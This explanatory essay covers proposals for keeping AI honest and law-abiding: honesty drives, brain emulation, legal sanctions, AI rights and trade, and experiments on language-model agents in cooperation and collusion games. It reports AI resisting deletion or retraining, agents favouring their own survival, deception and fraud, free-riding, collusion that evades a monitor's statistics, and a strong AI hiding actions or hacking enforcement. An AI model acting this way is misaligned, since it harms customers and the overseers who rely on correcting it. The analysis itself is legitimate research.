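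The person-first route seems easier to build, since engineers could decide that the AI should seek Hugh's approval. But they could not easily control which part of Hugh's approval it learned from. Every instance would involve Hugh showing approval, but only some would involve honesty. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to seem honest, which is easier to learn than being honest because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across.

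Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for honesty. He would build an AI that dislikes confusion and delights in understanding things, in the hope that it would come to admire people who seek the truth and share it, and then take pride in doing the same. Any AI with goals would want to avoid confusion for its own purposes, but the pride should make it honest with others. He thinks he became honest this way himself.

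Byrnes would use such an AI to think about the dangers of superintelligence and discuss the options with people, who would make the decisions. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", because an AI eager to please would tell people what they wanted to hear. An AI that only shares its conclusions should also need less perfect values than one that acts on them by itself, although this difference could shrink if the AI is very persuasive. Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, and favours it only because the alternatives seem worse.

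The step from enjoying the truth to being honest with other people is the weakest part of his account. He used to think this step relied on people assuming that others share their interests, but an intelligent AI would soon correct that false belief. He now suspects that different thoughts somehow interfere with each other in the brain, but he is still unsure of the details. He also admits that a plan modelled on his own temperament may appeal to him because it is familiar.

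His other example of the desire-first route may also depend on the balance of power. Byrnes suggests that everyone learns how good it is to have compassionate people around, comes to admire compassion, and then takes pride in being compassionate. This makes sense for people, who all need help at times, but an AI that never needed anyone's compassion might have no reason to start admiring it. A love of understanding could develop without that need, so honesty is probably the better candidate for this route.

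### Emulating people chosen for their character

Whole brain emulation would not require anyone to understand these drives, because the scan would include them along with everything the person had learned. Supporters could therefore argue for emulating exceptionally trustworthy people instead of building an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Someone would first have to choose which people to copy. One reader of Berg's proposal asked whether this would be done by lottery, by finding a person of average character on some scale, or by appointing a committee of academics. Excluding psychopaths is sensible, but the reader thought psychopathy was hard to test for and only one of many reasons to distrust someone. Most of the Swiss students who exploited their followers, for example, were presumably not psychopaths.

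Even a fairly good test could select mostly the wrong people. Suppose one candidate in ten would stay decent with unchecked power, and a test passes 90 percent of those candidates and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, 9 decent ones and 18 others would pass, so only a third of those selected would be decent. Adding a second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors would raise the share to about 69 percent of those who passed both. But the errors would probably be related, because anyone who behaves well only when watched could pass both tests.

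Candidates' past behaviour does not solve this problem, because nearly all of them will have lived among people who could punish them. Leopold's record in Belgium was a poor guide to how he would treat the Congolese. The power might also attract some volunteers, and organisers who were free to choose might pick people like themselves.

Copying would then change the person's situation. If ten different people each have an 80 percent chance of objecting to a harmful plan and decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is about one in ten million. Ten identical copies of one person who have seen the same information would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that nobody objects could be close to 20 percent. Having even a few objectors matters because people are more likely to object when others do. In Milgram's experiments, hardly anyone continued after two other teachers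 refused.

Faster computers would let an emulation think faster. At 100 times human speed, waiting an hour for a colleague to answer a question would be the equivalent of waiting four days. Immigrants' political preferences take decades to move towards those of natives, but an emulation would experience 20 years in 73 days. Its values need not change at the same rate, but its supervisors would have little time to notice if they did.

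The emulation would also lose most of the people who had kept the original person honest. Its family and friends would think and speak too slowly for normal conversation, and it would meet few other emulations unless someone created them. At first it might have less power than an ordinary person, because its operators could pause or delete it. That would give it a strong reason to behave well, so the operators would not find out whether they had chosen the right person until they no longer had that control.

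Byrnes shares the concern about imbalances of power and adds practical objections. He would like scanning technology to arrive before brain-like AGI. If AGI came first, he thinks people would have a couple of years at best to use it to develop emulation, perhaps by having it invent tiny robots that could enter a living brain and record trillions of connections. Even with a complete scan, it would be hard to get the emulation running without dangerous long-term changes to its personality. People would also have to trust the AGI that did this work, so they would already need to have made an AI safe.

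Emulating many different people at the same speed would restore some of the social checks that a single emulation would lose. The emulations could argue, notice each other's lies and unite against anyone who tried to take control, as members of a forager band do. But someone would have to decide how much computing power each received, who could make copies and what happened to those who broke the rules. The emulations' good behaviour would then depend partly on these institutions, as people's does.

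## Governing AI agents by law and sanctions

If institutions keep people honest, they might also restrain machines whose motives are nothing like ours. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that we should worry less about whether future robots share our values and more about whether they are subject to the same laws as we are.

### Peace with strangers

Hanson thinks we should judge robots by whether they are productive and law-abiding, much as we would judge a new country if we had to leave our own. We would probably look for jobs, cheap goods and safety from robbery and murder, rather than compare how people there answer surveys about their values. Once robots far surpass us, we would be more like retirees choosing where to live. We would have little work to sell, but if the robots respected property rights, modest savings could buy a comfortable life in a very rich economy.

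In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned that people could not expect to survive in the long run under a powerful AI indifferent to their existence. Hanson argues that our distant ancestors had good reason to fear strangers, because they could keep the peace only with people they knew. Since then people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which depend much more on commitments and monitoring than on sympathy. Strangers have to be predictable and speak a language we can translate, but they need not want what we want. Different tastes can even help, since robots that prefer mountain views will not bid up the price of seaside houses.

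Hanson accepts that robots might start wars or outbid people for scarce things. He advises having robots and people live intermingled, so that alliances form between them, and using the same institutions for both. If robots needed the courts to settle disputes with each other, they would have a reason not to wreck those courts in order to rob people.

Another argument for law is that outsiders can check whether someone obeys it. Nobody outside a paint company can tell how much its managers care about clean water, but an inspector can test the river. An AI cleverer than people would be even harder to judge than a company, so a simple rule might protect the public better than a developer's assurance that the AI has good values. An AI that shared our values would still be better in principle, because it would want people to flourish and would do far more for them than one that only traded with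 them. The argument for law assumes that no single AI becomes stronger than the rest of society. If one did, nobody could enforce the rules, and its values would matter most.

### When the strong no longer need the law

The main objection to Hanson is that law protects weak people only while strong people need it or cannot escape it. Working people respect retirees' savings partly because the same law protects their own, and partly because they expect to retire. An AI would never become an elderly human, so it would lack the second reason. It could also obey the law when dealing with its equals while robbing everyone else. Similarly, Leopold II's Belgian subjects had a parliament and a constitution while his soldiers plundered the Congo.

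Hanson himself mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their keep. He can reply that horses owned nothing, whereas people would have savings and legal rights. But those rights would depend on courts and police that the robots might control.

Strong parties do not always attack weak ones. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and they mostly leave jellyfish alone. But people have also driven rainforest species to extinction by clearing land, without wishing them any harm.

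*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) models when a powerful party has to treat its members well. Agents can hand decisions to a centre, which saves them money but may exploit them, and their only defence is to leave. The value the centre would lose if a member left limits how badly it can treat them. If members share a fixed cost of 100 equally, one member's departure leaves the others 50 more to pay in a group of two, but only 5 more in total in a group of twenty. The threat to leave therefore weakens as the group grows, even though each member saves more. The threat would not restrain a powerful AI that lost nothing when someone left.

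### Trade as a reason not to attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, try to give humans and AIs a lasting reason to keep the peace. They imagine an AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner may legally delete or retrain the AI, which would stop it from achieving its goals, so the AI has a reason to resist. People who expect it to resist have a reason to strike first. The table gives their illustrative payoffs.

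| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side gains by attacking. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI with legal penalties would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but people would be giving something up and could later change their minds. This solution is also fragile because it depends on the exact payoffs. An obedient AI must get more than 1,000, or it would do better by fighting. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving the AI alone. Meeting both conditions takes more than 4,000 in total, so it is possible if a successful surprise attack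 is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999.

One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have won by destroying the other.

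This calculation leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But with a steady discount, even an endless series of deals has a limited value. If each deal counts for 1 percent less than the one before, the whole series is worth only 300. It is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per deal. That could happen in a busy economy, since at a discount of 5 percent a year, about 90 deals a year would be enough. An AI that expected to stop needing people soon would have much less reason to wait.

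Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, each side still has to trust the other, because a side that is attacked gets 1,000 if it fights and nothing if it trades. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. In the simplified version of the game, if trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose it only if it is 99.9 percent sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 percent sure.

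Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today, and Israelis were more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. This evidence may not apply to AI agents, which, unlike human traders, might be able to replace their partners with copies of themselves.

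Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why an AI would keep trading with people it could outperform at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. This explains why trading with the secretary is better for the surgeon than ignoring her, but not why it is better than taking her property.

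### AI that learns local rules

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, have worked with colleagues on AI that learns the norms of the people or machines around it by watching what they punish. Developers would not have to write down every rule in advance.

In a 2022 study, Raphael Köster, Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues trained simulated agents to gather berries by trial and error. One kind of berry was poisonous, but it harmed the agents only later, so they had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when other agents punished those who ate it. Adding a pointless ban on a harmless berry improved the agents' overall results, because it gave them more practice at enforcing rules.

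A year later, Eugene Vinitsky, Leibo and colleagues built agents with a component that learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved by observing who punished whom. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. They developed social norms, which under some conditions helped the whole group.

The results fit the evidence from children, who learn different rules in different places and then start to enforce them. The main danger is also the same, since an agent that learns whatever its neighbours punish will learn bad norms as readily as good ones. The agents in these simulations learned norms because others could punish them. If an agent became too powerful to punish, its designers would have to hope that it had internalised the norms and would still follow them.

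### Language models choose between two sets of rules

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents respond to sanctions. They adapted the experiment in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same language model played for 15 rounds, with the same payoffs and sanctions as people had. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round, and would earn 52 if everyone contributed everything or 40 if nobody contributed.

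The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw what everyone had done in the previous five rounds. They had no instructions to maximise their earnings or to cooperate. The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | 1.66 |
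| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. The researchers defined a free rider as an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer. None of the ordinary models' agents was a free rider, whereas 69 percent of o1-mini's contributions were that low. Its contributions fell towards zero over the game, and one of its agents explained that it could earn most by contributing nothing in a group that had no means of enforcing cooperation.

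Llama's results closely resemble those of people, but it reached them differently. Most people avoided sanctions until they had seen free riders undermine cooperation in groups without them. The models' figures are averages over all rounds, and Llama's agents chose sanctions in all but two of 525 decisions. They cannot have learned from experience that sanctions were better, because they hardly ever tried anything else.

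Llama's agents also barely used the power to punish. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. Rewards had not sustained cooperation among people. Llama's agents may have cooperated without needing enforcement, which would make them poor evidence that enforcement works on AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that this kind of cooperation might be less stable in the long term.

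Sanctions did not help the reasoning models either. Agents running high-effort o3-mini earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than if nobody had contributed. With the same average contribution and no punishment, they would have earned about 47.5. The results for this model and o1-preview each come from a single game because the models were expensive to run, while the other models played five.

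### Do newer models free-ride too?

Models released later in 2025 no longer show such a clear split. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. When the models played once with no further rules, the recent ones nearly always chose the selfish option, with or without reasoning, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

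But Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not. GPT-4o, which took part in both studies, contributed about two-thirds of its tokens in the earlier one but nothing about 80 percent of the time in the later public goods game. The instruction probably explains some of that difference. The later game was also played only once, which may explain some of the rest. So the newer models may not be more selfish by default than older ones, although they consistently pursue a selfish goal when given one.

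Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that could make it in each model's interest to cooperate. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0 percent if everyone acted selfishly to 100 percent if everyone cooperated.

| Added rule | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see a new partner's past choices | 32% |
| Players also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
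| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Players can sign binding contracts | 80% |

The models wrote the contracts themselves and voted on them. In one of the games, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If they agree that a selfish player must pay a cooperative one 2 points, being selfish earns 1 point whatever the other player does, and cooperating earns 2. Players who care only about their own points will then cooperate, and in most of their written reasoning the models did appeal to their own interest.

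Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. With no added rule, the more cooperative models would disappear. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, 90 to 100 percent of outcomes would become cooperative. This supports Powers and colleagues' view that good rules can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. But the software carried out every contract perfectly, so no model could break one and avoid paying.

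Weaker enforcement had much less effect in a simulated market where sellers, like mechanics, knew better than buyers which service the buyers needed. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers running on GPT-5.1 were dishonest by default and often defrauded their customers. Letting buyers remember how particular sellers had treated them had a small positive effect. Buyers paid attention mostly to prices, so a bad reputation did dishonest sellers little harm.

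Some models respond to how others treat them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The models' choices depended first on a partner's reputation and then increasingly on how the partner played. In a game where cooperating was always in a player's own interest, they cooperated every time. They therefore behaved somewhat like human conditional cooperators, though perhaps for purely strategic reasons.

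### When punishment backfires

Two studies of other models found that letting players punish each other did not help. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 fairly small models that anyone can download. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same basic payoffs as the students in 16 cities. Of the nine models he could compare, four contributed significantly less by the last round when punishment was possible, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions generally fell most among the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

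*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people who had played the same game. Punishment raised people's last-round contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the models'. Many of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. They did this in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so revenge, which may lead people to punish contributors, cannot explain it. The largest model whose targeting the paper describes, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors, so limited ability may be part of the problem.

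Punishment worked much better in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which followed one model through training that rewarded it for a group's results. Without punishment, its average contribution reached 81 percent of the endowment after 100 training steps, fell to 31 percent by step 150 and then partly recovered. With punishment, it stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. Testing the model only in games with punishment would not have revealed the drop.

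The model also became less willing to hunt the stag as training continued, and more often gave the safety of a guaranteed payoff as its reason. Its written reasoning did not become more openly selfish. This matters for the plan to keep the peace through trade, because even an AI that isn't greedy may abandon a profitable partnership if it doubts that the other side will keep to it.

The 2025 result therefore holds only in part. Reasoning can still reduce cooperation. When Bin Tareaf asked one small model to think step by step, its cooperation rate in another game fell by 99 percentage points. But reasoning models cooperate when the rules make it worthwhile, and in the *CoopEval* tests they were no more selfish than similar models without reasoning. The effect of sanctions depends on which model receives them and who decides whom to punish.

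### A written ban compared with fines

A central authority can avoid some of the problems that arise when players punish each other. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such an authority in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much to produce of two goods, whose prices fell as output rose. If each firm specialized in a different good, both could keep prices high at their customers' expense. The authority's job was to stop the firms from cooperating in this way.

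The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules. With no rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. When the instructions included a ban on collusion, 44 percent still did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

In the third version, a program looked for signs that the firms had divided the market, then issued warnings, fines and occasionally suspensions. Fines started at 35 percent of a firm's profit in a round and could rise to all of it. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs. To deter collusion, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must at least equal the gain. If colluding brings in an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least 200. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*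 (2026), likewise aims to make compliance the best choice for any AI agent, whatever the agent wants.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the firms did not simply read the rules and obey. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the program looked for market division using much the same statistics that the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could have learned to avoid the patterns those statistics detect while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16 percent, which suggests real competition, but the fines account for part of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

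Even so, the gap between the ban and the fines is large, and it appeared in all six combinations of models. Similarly, diplomats in New York knew the parking rules all along, but many obeyed only when the city could take their licence plates. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) also found that identical AI traders produced different results when the researcher changed only the rules of exchange.

### How far the games can be trusted

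Language models are trained on text about many of these experiments, so they may repeat a famous result instead of working out what to do. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, which made it sensible to reject anything less. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason followed the new incentive closely. Another began to reject offers of 30 or less but lost points by accepting 33 and 37. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, so this model was probably repeating human behavior described in its training data.

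Trivial details can also change the results. In another of his tests, reversing the order of the two options lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Two models stopped cooperating entirely when he described them as self-interested. People respond to wording too, but with effects this large, it is risky to judge a model's character from a single version of a game.

Instructions also affect which institutions models will accept. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents fished a shared lake and voted on rules, including proposals to remove a member. Seven of the eight models favoured their own survival over another agent's. On average, agents accepted their own removal 4 percent of the time when fish were plentiful and 34 percent when scarcity was fatal. Telling agents that removal required evidence and a prior warning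 cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. Giving them different goals also changed their votes, so whoever writes the instructions may influence such a community more than its members do.

The most serious limit is that the players had roughly equal power. In the public goods games, a token spent on punishment reduced any target's payoff by the same amount, and nobody could refuse to pay. A much stronger AI might hide what it was doing, persuade the enforcers to ignore it or break into the system that collected the fines. The results therefore support using sanctions on agents that cannot escape them, but they cannot show how an agent would behave if it became able to escape.

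*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes rules to prevent such an imbalance, including a tax on AI agents that accumulate excessive or dangerous amounts of computing power. It also suggests safety certificates that would let an agent charge more, so that careful agents do not lose business to faster, less careful ones. These measures address the main objection to Hanson more directly than fines for particular offences. But the tax would have to take effect while the authorities could still make the most powerful agents pay it.
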